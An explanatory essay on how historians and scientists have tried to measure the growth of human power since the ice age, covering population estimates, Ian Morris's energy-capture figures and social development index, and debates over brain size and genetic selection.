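# Measuring the growth of human power over the Holocene

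## What "human power" could mean and what changed after the ice age

The Holocene epoch began about 11,700 years ago, at the end of the last ice age. The human population has since grown from a few million, nearly all of whom lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, to more than eight billion. Farms now feed almost everyone, fossil fuels supply most of the energy people use, and a few governments have nuclear weapons. The human brain seems to have changed little since the ice age. Historians, economists and ecologists have tried to measure how much more powerful people became, and their estimates range from about tenfold to many thousandfold.

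Most of that spread comes from disagreement about what to count, though poor data explains part of it. One researcher measures the energy people capture, another the share of the world's plant growth they take, and another the damage their weapons could do, and these quantities grew at different rates. The choice of measure matters to anyone who reasons from the human past, including writers who compare the human rise over other animals with what AI systems might one day do.

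### Choices behind a measure

Power, loosely, is the ability to bring about what one wants. Measuring it across twelve thousand years requires several decisions, some of which can change the answer by a factor of ten or more. One is whether to measure power per person or in total. If an average person today had ten times as much power as a forager did, and a thousand times as many people were alive, individual power would have grown tenfold and the total power of the species ten-thousandfold.

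A researcher must also decide whose power to measure. The historian Ian Morris, in slides hosted by the Hoover Institution, charts "peak energy capture" in kilocalories per person per day. A series like this tracks the leading core, the most developed region at each date, wherever it is. A famine in a poorer region would lower the world average but not the peak.

Absolute power is what a group can do, and relative power is how that compares with what a particular rival can do. If two neighbouring kingdoms each double their armies, both can do more damage than before, but neither gains power relative to the other. Capacity also differs from realised effect. A missile that sits unused in its silo for forty years increases the damage a state could do, even though it has destroyed nothing.

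Power over nature also differs from power over other people. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life's Quest for Energy*, the greenhouse gases that people produce now trap more than 4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 2 million gigawatts in all. A pharaoh who could order thousands of labourers to haul stone had power over people, which is hard to add up across a species because whenever one person commands, others have to obey.

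A large effect on nature need not show control over it, either. The same essay compares people with cyanobacteria, the microbes whose photosynthesis unintentionally raised the oxygen in the atmosphere some 2.4 billion years ago. Measures of human impact on plants and animals count side effects together with intended ones, so they may mislead when read as measures of power.

### The timeline and the number of people

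Farming began in southwest Asia near the start of the Holocene, when the climate grew milder and steadier and seed-bearing grasses spread. *From Pleistocene to Holocene*, a study of that region's prehistory, links the shift to rapid population growth and to the first fairly large communities to live together permanently. Farming and urban life arose independently in different parts of the world within the past 10,000 years, according to *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*.

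Cities, states and writing appeared in Mesopotamia during the fourth millennium BCE. Chinese alchemists had discovered gunpowder by about the ninth century CE. In the 18th century people began to burn fossil fuels in industrial quantities, and in 1945 the United States built and used the first nuclear weapons. Population, industry and pollution have since risen faster than at any other time on record, a period that Quanta Magazine and many environmental scientists call the Great Acceleration.

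Nobody counted foragers at the time, so their numbers have to be estimated. *Historical Estimates of World Population*, a table of published estimates, gives a range of 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE, 5 to 20 million for 5000 BCE and 170 to 400 million for the year 1. These estimates are less independent than they look. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 work by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for all his figures before 1500. Two such series may agree only because one author borrowed from the other. Modern databases also combine earlier sources. Our World in Data's *Population, 10,000 BCE to 2023* (2024) joins a historical reconstruction named HYDE to figures from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, and from the United Nations.

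Recent population figures are much more certain. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8 billion in 2023 and projects 8.2 billion for July 2026, while the UN (2024) puts it at 8.2 billion in 2024. This two-year difference is small compared with the tenfold uncertainty in the starting population. Reaching 8.2 billion is an 820-fold rise from 10 million, an 8,200-fold rise from 1 million, and about a 2,000-fold rise from McEvedy and Jones's own figure of 4 million.

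### Growth factors, doublings and logarithmic scales

A growth factor is the later value of a measure divided by the earlier one. Large factors are easier to compare by eye when converted to doublings. A 46-fold rise is about 5.5 doublings (log₂ 46 ≈ 5.5), since five doublings multiply a quantity by 32 and six by 64. The growth of world population from 4 million to 8.2 billion is 11 doublings, or between 9.7 and 13 across the whole range of starting estimates. The UN projects that population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, only a third of a doubling above its 2024 level.

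Multiplying growth factors is equivalent to adding their doublings. In the example, the tenfold rise per person is 3.3 doublings and the thousandfold rise in population is 10, for a total of 13.3.

A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. On an ordinary scale, recent values are so large that earlier changes are hard to see. In his slides at the Hoover Institution, Morris charts energy capture up to the year 2000 on an axis that reaches 250,000 kilocalories. To show the earlier changes, he redraws the chart to stop at the year 1500, with an axis that reaches 35,000.

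McEvedy and Jones's world population figures have the same shape. They rise from 7 million people in 4000 BCE to 14 million in 3000 BCE, 27 million in 2000 BCE, 50 million in 1000 BCE and 100 million in 500 BCE. On a linear chart that extends to today's 8.2 billion, all of these look like zero. On a logarithmic scale they climb steadily at about one doubling per millennium, until the last doubling, which took only 500 years. By these figures, roughly half of the doublings since 10,000 BCE had happened by the year 1.

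Growth factors do not suit every measure. A share of a whole cannot exceed 100 per cent, so one that starts at 10 per cent can rise at most tenfold. A composite score may lack a true zero, so a doubled score need not mean doubled power. A capacity that nobody had at the start, such as the ability to set off a nuclear explosion, has no growth factor.

### Did brains stay the same?

It is unclear whether the human brain stayed the same while human power grew enormously. Anthropologists disagree about whether brains shrank, and geneticists have found signs of selection on variants associated with cognitive traits today. Accounts of the human rise often assume that the brain did not change, and conclude that the growth in power must have come from culture, larger populations and accumulated knowledge.

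DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, compiled 985 estimates of braincase volume covering ten million years, 699 of them from Holocene people. They fitted a line whose slope could change and used the data to estimate when it did. Two of these change points fell early in the history of the genus *Homo*, while brains were growing. The last fell about 3,000 years ago, with a confidence interval of 1,000 to 5,000 years, and the slope after it implies a loss of roughly a tenth of brain volume by today. Smaller bodies would account for only a small part of such a loss. DeSilva and colleagues suggested instead that people who can store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions in groups each need less brain, and drew a parallel with ant colonies.

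The date rests on very few skulls. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, found only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, while more than half of the whole collection dated from the final hundred years. Farming and complex societies also reached different regions at different times, so a single worldwide date would be odd even if the explanation were right. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged modern human brain size by century, they found no significant change point over either the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000. They concluded that brain size has been remarkably stable for 300,000 years.

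In their reply, *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) granted that the large number of recent skulls in their data might have pulled their date for the shrinkage towards the present or hidden an earlier change. They objected to averaging by century, which gives a lone skull from one century the same weight as hundreds from another. In their revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Pleistocene, the epoch before the Holocene, average 1,458 cubic centimetres. Their own modern sample averages 1,304 and a 1984 survey of 5,288 skulls averages 1,349, a drop of 7 to 11 per cent. The 19 earlier studies they list report an average drop of 8.5 per cent.

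This is better evidence for the shrinkage than for its date. A comparison of averages before and after does not depend on 23 skulls, though it assumes that 136 fossils fairly represent the people of their time. Individual variation is also wide. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a mean of 1,499 millilitres for 29 skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, but the smallest held 1,285, less than either modern average. Nobody in the dispute claims that brains grew. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* argues against using brain volume as a guide to ability, since culture and technology advanced while brains lost about a tenth of their size.

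In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. For each trait they computed a polygenic score, a weighted sum of the genetic variants associated with the trait in people alive today. They then tested whether the average score moved in one direction by more than migration and chance would produce. The score for height shows an overwhelming trend that disappears after correcting for migration and chance. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* likewise traces height differences between northern and southern Europe to ancestry from steppe peoples rather than to selection.

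After the correction, the score for performance on intelligence tests still rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, give or take 0.12. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago. (The web page for *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the geneticist David Reich, one of the researchers, rounds the rise up to roughly a full standard deviation.) Scores for years of schooling and household income also rose. The schooling result held when the team used weights from studies of East Asians, and held more weakly with weights from comparisons within families. The team found no signal for brain volume.

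This does not prove that people grew cleverer by that amount. The change is measured relative to the spread of the genetic score, and the score predicts only part of the difference between people's test results. Preliterate societies had no tests, schooling or household income, and Akbari and colleagues warn that selection may have acted on something else, because the variants behind these scores overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* adds that genetic studies of intelligence measure performance under a Western education system. The sample also comes from one part of the world, while farming and cities arose in several.

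The timing of the genetic change limits how much it could explain. Its signal fades about 2,000 years ago, before half of the doublings of world population and long before fossil fuels. The skulls show a loss of a tenth of brain volume, which is a fall of about 0.15 of a doubling, while the number of people doubled 11 times. A small difference in ability could still have had large effects once people could build on each other's work, and the skull and genetic evidence can't rule that out. But it does make it hard to argue that individual brains improved nearly as much as the measures of power grew.

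### Five measures of power

Most attempts to put a number on human power use one of five measures, and each embodies some of the choices set out above.

| Measure | What it counts | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | Energy that people take from their surroundings as food, feed, fuel and raw materials | Kilocalories per person per day |
| Social development index | A society's ability to get things done, as scored by Ian Morris | Points |
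| Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) | Plant growth that people harvest or prevent by using land | Per cent of the growth there would be without people |
| Biomass | Total weight of people and livestock, compared with wild mammals | Tonnes of live weight or of carbon |
| Destructive capacity | Damage that a society's weapons and forces could do | No agreed unit; explosive yield and scores are two options |

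## Energy captured per person and in total

Everything people do takes energy, so historians can use energy capture to study both foragers and factory workers. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) counts food, including feed for working animals and for animals raised to be eaten. He also counts fuel, including firewood, coal, oil, wind, water and nuclear power, and the raw materials in buildings, tools, pots and clothes.

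Economists more often compare societies by wages or gross domestic product, because modern governments publish good statistics on both. Foragers had no wages, but they ate, burned wood and made things, so energy capture can be used to compare much earlier societies. Its drawback is that it counts a kilocalorie of firewood the same as a kilocalorie of jet fuel. It also leaves out energy that people affect without using, such as the heat that greenhouse gases trap, which is now roughly a hundred times as much as people get from all their fuels.

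Food differs from other uses of energy because a person can eat only so much. Adults who eat much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day for long lose the strength to work and die early, and those who eat much more than 3,000 become obese and also tend to die early. Producing a diet can take more energy than it contains, because an animal needs about ten calories of feed for each calorie of meat. Counting this feed, Morris puts a meat-rich modern diet at about 10,000 kilocalories a day. Other uses have no similar limit. A forager needs firewood, clothes, weapons, baskets and a simple shelter, while an American can heat a large house, drive to work and fly abroad. Food makes up about half of a forager's energy capture but only about 4 per cent of an American's, even with animal feed included.

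### Cook's six stages and Morris's series

In 1971 Earl Cook, a geoscientist at Texas A&M University, published a diagram in *Scientific American* that divided the human past into six stages. His earliest humans captured about 2,000 kilocalories per person per day, barely enough to live on. Excluding food, hunter-gatherers captured about 2,000, farmers in southwest Asia around 5000 BCE captured 8,000, and farmers in northwest Europe around 1400 CE captured 20,000. Including food, western Europeans in 1860 captured 77,000 and North Americans in the 1970s captured 230,000.

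World historians have used the diagram ever since, although Cook gave no sources for it. Morris (2022) calls this infuriating in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*. The diagram also has only six points, which leave most of history blank. Morris set out to replace them with dated estimates, which also form one of the four parts of his social development index. He defines the West as the societies that grew out of the first farming communities of southwest Asia, and his main series follows their leading core. For most of the Holocene, this core lay between Iraq, Egypt and Greece. It stretched to Italy under the Romans, moved into western Europe after 1400 and had reached North America by 1900.

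Morris worked from the best-known dates to the least-known. For the year 2000 he used United Nations statistics. For 1900 and 1800 he combined figures for fossil and plant fuels, including those of the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, with Angus Maddison's population estimates. He then turned to the Mediterranean world of 500 BCE to 200 CE, because economic historians have estimated how much people consumed there. Next he estimated energy capture for the foragers of about 14,000 BCE. He thinks fairly confident estimates are possible for them, since people who own very little cannot capture much more energy than they eat and burn. He filled in the long gaps between these periods last.

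| Date | Kilocalories per person per day in the Western core | Multiple of the 10,000 BCE value |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 BCE | 5,000 | 1 |
| 5000 BCE | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| 3000 BCE | 12,000 | 2.4 |
| 1000 BCE | 20,000 | 4 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 6.2 |
| 700 CE | 25,000 | 5 |
| 1500 CE | 27,000 | 5.4 |
| 1800 CE | 38,000 | 7.6 |
| 1900 CE | 92,000 | 18.4 |
| 2000 CE | 230,000 | 46 |

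Energy capture per person in the leading core rose 46-fold, or about 5.5 doublings, between 10,000 BCE and 2000 CE. It doubled about 2.6 times in the ten thousand years before the year 1, gained less than a third of a doubling over the next 1,800 years, and then doubled another 2.6 times in two centuries. About 85 per cent of the increase in kilocalories came after 1800, although nearly half of the doublings had occurred by Roman times.

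The growth factor also depends on which country the series ends in. Morris made a parallel series for the East, the societies that grew out of early farming in China. In 1800 the Yangzi delta captured about 36,000 kilocalories per person, almost as much as Britain's 38,000. By 1900 Japan was the Eastern core, with 49,000, and in 2000 it captured 104,000. A series that ended in Japan instead of the United States would show a 21-fold rise since 10,000 BCE. Few people would say that the Japanese of 2000 were less than half as capable as Americans, so the gap is a reason not to treat energy capture as power itself.

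### How firm the figures are

Morris admits that combining such varied evidence takes constant guesswork, and he doubts that experts will ever agree on exact Western figures for dates before 1700. He thinks they would agree, though, on which periods ranked higher. He expects almost all to say that the core captured more energy per person in 1000 CE than in the Mediterranean "dark age" around 1000 BCE, and few to say that it captured as much in 1000 CE as under Rome. But the order would be the same even if every figure before 1700 were a third too high.

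The estimates are weakest for the 13,500 years between the foragers of 14,000 BCE and the Mediterranean of 500 BCE. Morris compares his estimates for this period with what two steady rates of growth would have produced. If energy capture had grown by the same number of kilocalories every century, it would have reached about 16,700 by 5000 BCE. Growth by the same percentage every century would have brought it to about 12,800. Morris's estimate is only 8,000, because he judges that growth was very slow until farmers began to use ploughs and sped up again after the first governments formed. Archaeologists have found houses at Abu Hureyra in Syria and temples at Eridu in Iraq that people rebuilt on the same spot for many centuries. Such remains show fairly well what people built, but converting them into kilocalories per person takes a lot of judgement.

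For later periods, Morris can check his estimates against physical traces. Ancient smelters released lead that settled in ice and peat bogs, and the number of shipwrecks from each century roughly indicates how much trade crossed the Mediterranean. Neither record depends on what ancient writers chose to record. Both are better evidence for when the Roman economy grew and shrank than for how many kilocalories each Roman used.

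In his 2022 paper, Morris writes that he kept ending up with numbers close to Cook's. This is only partly independent confirmation, because by his own account in 2010, Morris started from Cook's figures. He used them to fix the normal order of magnitude for each kind of society, then looked for evidence of how far the real cores had departed from it. His estimates do differ from Cook's in places. For example, his farmers of 5000 BCE capture 8,000 kilocalories including food, while Cook's capture that much excluding food. Still, a researcher who starts from an existing estimate is likely to finish near it when the evidence is thin.

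Morris published his data again in a 2013 book, *The Measure of Civilization*, apparently without any large revision. Charts of the 2013 data have the same shape and range as the 2010 figures, though small corrections would not be visible at that scale. Such corrections would not matter much here. If the forager figure for 10,000 BCE were wrong by a fifth in either direction, the rise by 2000 CE would be between 38-fold and 58-fold, instead of 46-fold. No plausible error in the forager figure would make the rise fivefold or 500-fold, because people cannot live on much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day and mobile foragers had little use for 50,000.

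### The ceiling on farming societies

In Morris's series, no farming society captured much more than 30,000 kilocalories per person per day. Roman Italy reached about 31,000, of which perhaps 25,000 was non-food energy. The Western core then fell to 25,000 by 700 CE and did not pass the Roman level until about 1700, although Morris thinks China under the Song dynasty had matched it by about 1100. He concludes that agrarian empires were held near an upper limit on energy capture for nearly two thousand years.

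The historian E. A. Wrigley called economies of this sort organic, because almost everything in them comes from living things. Grain, fodder, firewood, timber and wool all need land. To get more firewood, a kingdom has to give up fields or pasture or send people further to fetch it, and the animals that haul it need feeding too. Wind and water mills help a little, but only at good sites. Coal avoids this competition for land because it formed from plants that grew hundreds of millions of years ago, and a mine takes up far less ground than a forest that would yield the same heat.

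People had burned coal for warmth long before the 18th century, when, Morris argues, British entrepreneurs learned to turn its heat into motion. From the 19th century, people could also use the new energy to get more food. Railways and steamships carried grain from places with plenty to places that were short of it, and factories later made fertiliser. This loosened the oldest limit on population, which had kept most farming societies poor however much cloth or pottery they made.

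Morris's breakdown of his figure for 1800 allows a check on this account. Of the 38,000 kilocalories that he gives the core, about 7,000 came from fossil fuel, 6,000 from food and feed, and 25,000 from other plant and animal material. Without the fossil fuel, the total is 31,000, the same as the Roman figure. This match seems to support the ceiling strongly, but it may partly result from Morris's method, because peasants left few records of the wood they burned and he had to estimate it by comparison with other societies.

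The breakdown for 1900 fits less well. Fossil fuel supplied about 41,000 kilocalories per person, food and feed 8,000, and other plant and animal material 43,000. The non-fossil part was therefore 51,000, far above the supposed ceiling. Steam transport may explain this, because it let people bring timber, cotton and grain from land that nobody could have used so intensively before, and the core now included the well-forested northeast of the United States. The estimate for plant material may also be too high. Fossil fuel directly supplied a little under two-thirds of the increase over the century.

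The ceiling also depends heavily on the Roman estimate. Morris drew an alternative curve with lower values for Rome and higher ones for early modern Europe to test how much his conclusions depended on these estimates. With a lower Roman figure, growth would be slower before the year 1 and faster between Rome and 1700, so much of the long plateau would disappear. The break after 1800 would remain, because the records for the last two centuries are much better.

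### The world average

Most people have never lived in the leading core. The world average was probably about 4,000 kilocalories per person per day in the early Holocene, close to Morris's figure for foragers. By 2250 BCE it had risen to only about 5,100, compared with Morris's figure of 16,000 for the Western core. By 1670 it was about 8,800, when the core had more than 30,000. The world average then reached 14,400 by 1850 and 26,000 by 1950.

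Part of this gap arises because a new way of life raises the world average only as people take it up. Fischer-Kowalski, Krausmann and Pallua (2014), in *A sociometabolic reading of the Anthropocene*, divide the world's population since 10,000 BCE into hunter-gatherers, farmers and industrial people. If, for example, nine people in ten still foraged on 5,000 kilocalories a day and one in ten farmed on 16,000, the average would be just 6,100.

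Another part of the threefold gap may come from differences in what researchers count. Morris includes timber, fibres and other raw materials, while estimates of world energy use tend to focus on food, muscle power and fuel. This difference would make the leading core look further ahead than it was. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since a bigger supply of building timber usually went with more firewood and more working animals.

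In 2019 the world used about 609 exajoules of energy, an average of 19.3 terawatts (trillion watts). *Population Size Revisited* (2022) lists 24,113 terawatt-hours from hydroelectric, wind, solar, nuclear and other low-carbon sources that year and gives their share of the total as 14.08 per cent. This implies a similar total of about 171,000 terawatt-hours, or an average of 19.5 terawatts. Fossil fuels supplied nearly all of the remaining 86 per cent, with smaller amounts from wood, dung and crops grown for fuel.

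The 19.3 terawatts divided among the 7.676 billion people alive in mid-2019 comes to about 2,500 watts each, or 52,000 kilocalories a day. That is roughly ten times the 5,000 kilocalories of a forager in 10,000 BCE and 13 times the lower early Holocene average, but less than a quarter of what an American captured in 2000. If energy capture per person in the leading core grew at a steady rate through the 19th century, it passed the 2019 world average sometime in the 1830s.

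The comparison slightly understates the rise, because modern statistics of energy supply usually leave out food. Adding 2,500 kilocalories for each person would raise the 2019 average by about 5 per cent. Even if everyone ate a meat-rich diet and all the animal feed were counted, the average would rise by about 19 per cent, to 62,000 kilocalories, which is about 12 times the forager figure.

### From 1.2 gigawatts to 19 terawatts

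The total for the whole species grew far more than the average. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so 5,000 kilocalories a day is a steady flow of

5,000 × 4,184 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 242 watts.

Five million foragers, a mid-range estimate of the world population in 10,000 BCE, would together have used about 1.2 gigawatts. This is about the electrical output of one large nuclear reactor, and would have met the energy needs of some 110,000 Americans in 2000.

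Total energy capture rose from 1.2 gigawatts to 19.3 terawatts, an increase of about 16,000-fold, or 14 doublings. Population growth, from 5 million to 7.676 billion, contributed 10.6 of these doublings, and the tenfold growth in energy per person contributed 3.4. Measured in doublings, population growth accounts for three-quarters of the increase.

The estimated growth in total energy captured, unlike growth per person, depends heavily on how many foragers there were. Published estimates range from 1 to 10 million people, which puts the increase between 8,000-fold and 80,000-fold. Uncertainty about how much firewood each forager burned has little effect by comparison.

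People used more energy in the seven decades after 1950 than in all the earlier Holocene. They used about 14.6 zettajoules (a zettajoule is a thousand exajoules) before 1950, more than a third of it between 1850 and 1950, and about 22 zettajoules in the seven decades that followed.

Over the same history, energy capture therefore grew tenfold for an average person, 46-fold for an average person in the richest region, and 16,000-fold for everyone together. The per-person figures are the relevant ones for arguments about what individuals can do. The total matters more for effects that add up across people, such as felled forests or burned coal.

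The total can be a misleading measure of power because no single group controls all of it. The foragers of 10,000 BCE lived in small groups scattered over several continents and could not have put their 1.2 gigawatts to a single purpose. Modern governments and companies can direct much larger flows, but most of the 19.3 terawatts goes to separate homes, vehicles and workplaces whose owners want different things. If one group could direct all of it, that group would be far more powerful than any that exists now, though the total would be the same.

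### Captured energy and useful work

Captured energy is not the same as useful work, which is the part that ends up doing what somebody wanted. An open fire sends most of its heat into the air instead of the pot. A better stove cooks the same meal with less wood, so the household's energy capture falls although it can do just as much. In general,

useful work = energy captured × efficiency,

and the growth factor of useful work is the growth factor of capture multiplied by that of efficiency. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that foragers put 10 per cent of their energy to use and modern Americans put 40 per cent to use. The 46-fold rise in capture would then be a 184-fold rise in useful work.

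Morris describes long-run growth as people capturing more energy, using it more efficiently, and putting it to more uses. His series measures only the energy captured. Leaving out the other two does not make the series wrong, but anyone who reads it as a measure of power has to allow for them.

If foragers turned 10 per cent of their energy into work, efficiency could have grown at most tenfold, because no device can turn more than 100 per cent of its energy into work. This limit does not apply to the value of what the work achieves. Sending a radio message across an ocean takes a tiny fraction of the energy needed to carry a letter by ship. A society that replaced its mail ships with radios would therefore capture less energy and appear weaker by this measure.

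Efficiency has not risen everywhere. Industrial farming uses about ten units of energy for each unit of food energy it produces. Foragers who spent ten calories of effort to gather one calorie of food would have starved. Modern societies can farm this way because most of the energy comes from fuel, which lets a few farmers feed everyone else. The extra energy appears in the statistics as growth, although each person still gets only 2,000 to 3,000 kilocalories of food a day.

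World economic output provides a rough check on whether energy capture overstates or understates the growth in what people could do. Output per unit of energy fell for most of the Holocene and has risen since about 1850, so energy capture probably overstates that growth before the industrial era and understates it afterwards. But output is a poor guide to the distant past because most of what early farmers made never had a price.

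The 19th century provides a smaller test with better data. According to Morris, energy capture per person in the Western core rose from 38,000 to 92,000 kilocalories, or by 142 per cent. He calculates from the historian David Christian's figures that industrial output per person rose by 402 per cent in the same period. Morris attributes the difference to the plant material that industrial statistics usually omit. That is reasonable, since a household that burned wood in both 1800 and 1900 would hold down the growth of energy capture without affecting factory output. Better engines probably contributed too, since later steam engines could do much more work per tonne of coal than early ones.

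The 46-fold rise is therefore better evidence of how much energy people had than of how much they could accomplish with it. No single factor can correct for this, because efficiency differs between a lamp, an engine and a cooking fire, and the mix of uses changed along with the machines.

### Was anyone better off in 1800?

The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the average person in 1800 was "no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC". This may seem to conflict with the claim that human power per person had grown several times over by then.

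Clark's argument follows Thomas Malthus, the English economist who wrote about population in 1798. Suppose farmers find a better crop. For a while everyone eats more, so more children survive and the population grows. The same land must then feed more people, so food per person falls until the population stops growing and living standards are back where they started. The economist Robert Lucas took a similar view, and estimated that until about 1800 incomes in all societies had stayed at the equivalent of $400 to $800 a year.

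Morris replies that this is true of food but not of other goods, a distinction Malthus himself drew. People who want more cloth or pottery can usually make more because the raw materials are plentiful, but food production is limited by land. So even if a population grew until people ate no better than their ancestors, they could still have larger houses and more tools, pots and clothes. Food and non-food energy could diverge for thousands of years because people had few ways to turn non-food energy into food before the 19th century.

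Morris grants that, judging by their skeletons, people around 1500 CE typically had no better diets or health than people in 4000 BCE. But he thinks the supply of manufactured goods roughly tripled, because excavated houses from around 1500 CE are much better equipped than those from four to six thousand years earlier. His energy series rises by a similar factor, from 10,000 kilocalories in 4000 BCE to 27,000 in 1500 CE. The tripling is his own estimate, so it supports the series less than an independent count of household goods would.

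Clark has a partial answer, because he was writing about the average person and Morris's series follows the richest region. The world average is a fairer test. It grew about three-and-a-half-fold, from about 4,000 kilocalories in the early Holocene to 14,400 in 1850, and had already more than doubled by 1670. So the average person captured more energy than a forager well before factories could have affected most of the world.

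It is harder to say whether that made people better off. A farmer in northern Europe had to burn wood through winters that a forager in the tropics never faced. The feed for a plough ox counts as captured energy, yet the farmer may have needed the ox only because there were more people to feed. Rulers also took a large share of the energy for palaces, temples and armies. All of this raises energy capture without making an ordinary person's life better, so Clark could be roughly right about living standards even if Morris is right about energy.

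The dispute matters less for measuring power. Under Malthus's mechanism, better farming leads to more people rather than richer people, and more people can clear more land and fill larger armies. The world's population grew about 300-fold between the early Holocene and 1850, from some 4 million to 1.25 billion. If energy capture per person had stayed at the forager level, total energy capture would also have grown about 300-fold. Because the average per person rose, the total grew about 1,100-fold.

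## Scores built from the historical record

Two societies can capture the same amount of energy even if only one of them keeps written accounts and feeds a city of a million people. Morris's social development index gives points for some of these differences as well as for energy. He built it to settle an argument about why Western countries came to dominate the world. Some historians trace the Western lead to something ancient, such as Greek culture or a favourable climate. Others think East and West were about level until Europeans happened on fossil fuels some 200 years ago. Morris argues that both sides were making claims about social development, and that people had to measure it before they could explain it.

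Morris defines social development, in brief, as a society's ability to get things done. His longer definition covers how people feed, clothe and house themselves, explain the world around them, settle disputes, and gain power over other communities or resist it. He does not intend a high score as praise. He writes that modern Japan can do far more than medieval Japan could, but that we can't judge from this whether its people are worthier or happier.

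### From four traits to one number

Morris borrowed his approach from the United Nations, whose Human Development Index measures how well a country's people are doing by three traits: life expectancy, education and income. He looked for the smallest set of traits that would cover his own definition. Each had to be relevant, well documented, free of cultural bias, independent of the other traits and reasonably easy to measure, and experts had to roughly agree on the evidence for it. He chose energy capture, organization, war-making capacity and information technology.

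Each trait can earn up to 250 points in the year 2000, and the full 250 go to whichever region, East or West, did best at it in that year. Every other society receives points in proportion:

points = 250 × the society's value ÷ the best value in 2000.

The highest energy value is the United States' 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, which gets the maximum of 250 points. One point therefore stands for 920 kilocalories, and Japan, at 104,000 kilocalories, gets 113 points. The limit applies only to 2000, and Morris expects each region's total score to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100.

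In a talk about his book *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris (2013) scores organization by the population of the largest city, because archaeologists and economists have found that societies with bigger settlements tend to have more complex institutions. Tokyo was the largest city in 2000, with 26.7 million people, so each point stands for 106,800 residents. New York's 16.7 million people give the West 156.37 points. Rome, with about a million people in 1 CE, scores 9.36, and a settlement of much less than a thousand scores zero.

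City size is easy to compare across thousands of years, but it can miss much of a society's organization. London had 900,000 people in 1800 and scores 8.43, so by this measure Britain was slightly less organized than the Roman Empire. Yet Britain had a central bank, a stock exchange and a navy that could operate on the far side of the world.

Estimates of early city sizes also vary widely. One standard reference work puts Baghdad at 900,000 people in 900 CE, which implies more than 1,000 people per hectare. Morris thinks this is far too high, since large preindustrial cities rarely reached 200 people per hectare. He estimates that the West's largest city at that date had only 175,000 people.

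The information score combines how many people could read, write and calculate with how far their media could carry information. Morris sorts adult men into three levels of skill. Each 1 per cent of men adds 0.5 to a literacy score if they have full skills, 0.25 if they have medium skills, and 0.15 if they have basic skills, such as writing a name. He then adds a figure for women, which for most of history is a guess at how far they lagged behind men. He counts everyone in the West in 2000 as fully skilled, so men and women contribute 50 points each to a literacy score of 100.

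Next he multiplies this score by a factor for the reach of the available media, which is 2.5 for the electronic media of the West in 2000, 0.05 for the telegraphs and telephones of 1900, and 0.01 for everything earlier. The West's information score in 2000 is 100 × 2.5 = 250. Its score of 0.04 in 1 CE implies a literacy score of about 4 before the multiplier of 0.01.

The multipliers are little more than guesses. Morris knew of no earlier attempt to measure how much the capacity of information technology grew over the 20th century, so he chose a 50-fold rise based on his reading of the history of radio, telephones and computers. He considered using Moore's law, by which the cost-effectiveness of information storage and retrieval has doubled every 18 months since 1950. He rejected it because it would have made the West's score too small to measure before 1970, and he thought it ridiculous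 to say that information technology was negligible when people first landed on the Moon.

Between 1 CE and 2000, the Western information score rose 6,250-fold. Literacy rose 25-fold and the multiplier 250-fold, so most of the growth in information, the fastest-growing part of the index, comes from a number that Morris chose by judgement. His categories also had a large effect on Japan's score in 1900. Japan's literacy score was a little under half the West's, but its information score was less than a tenth of the West's because Morris classed its media as pre-electrical.

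He gives no points for speech or memory. This barely affects a comparison of East and West, because he has no reason to think people in one region talked or remembered better than people in the other. It matters more when comparing foragers with modern people, because foragers had to know hundreds of plants and animals and pass on what they knew, and none of that counts toward their score.

For war-making capacity, Morris judged how earlier forces compared with those of the United States in 2000. The table gives his Western scores for all four traits.

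| Trait | 10,000 BCE | 1 CE | 1800 CE | 1900 CE | 2000 CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 5.45 | 33.78 | 41.41 | 100.25 | 250.00 |
| Organization | 0 | 9.36 | 8.43 | 61.80 | 156.37 |
| War-making capacity | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| Information technology | 0 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 3.19 | 250.00 |
| Total | 5.45 | 43.30 | 50.63 | 170.24 | 906.37 |

### How the scoring rule shapes the result

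Morris gives the four traits equal points because he sees no reason to favour any of them. In his talk, he admits that equal weighting may be wrong, but says he can see no other way to do it. But the weights are equal only in 2000. Energy supplies 78 per cent of the Western score in 1 CE and 82 per cent in 1800. In *Developing Scales of Development*, a review of Morris's book, the cultural evolution researcher Thomas Currie (2014) finds that energy generally makes up three-quarters or more of the total.

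Energy capture grew much more slowly than the other traits. Between 1 CE and 2000 it rose 7.4-fold, while organization rose 16.7-fold, war-making capacity 2,083-fold and information technology 6,250-fold. All four scores are fixed at or near 250 points in 2000, so the ones that grew fastest must have been tiny in the past. The Romans had 13.5 per cent of the modern American score for energy but only 0.016 per cent for information. When Morris adds the four scores together, the small ones contribute almost nothing to the total.

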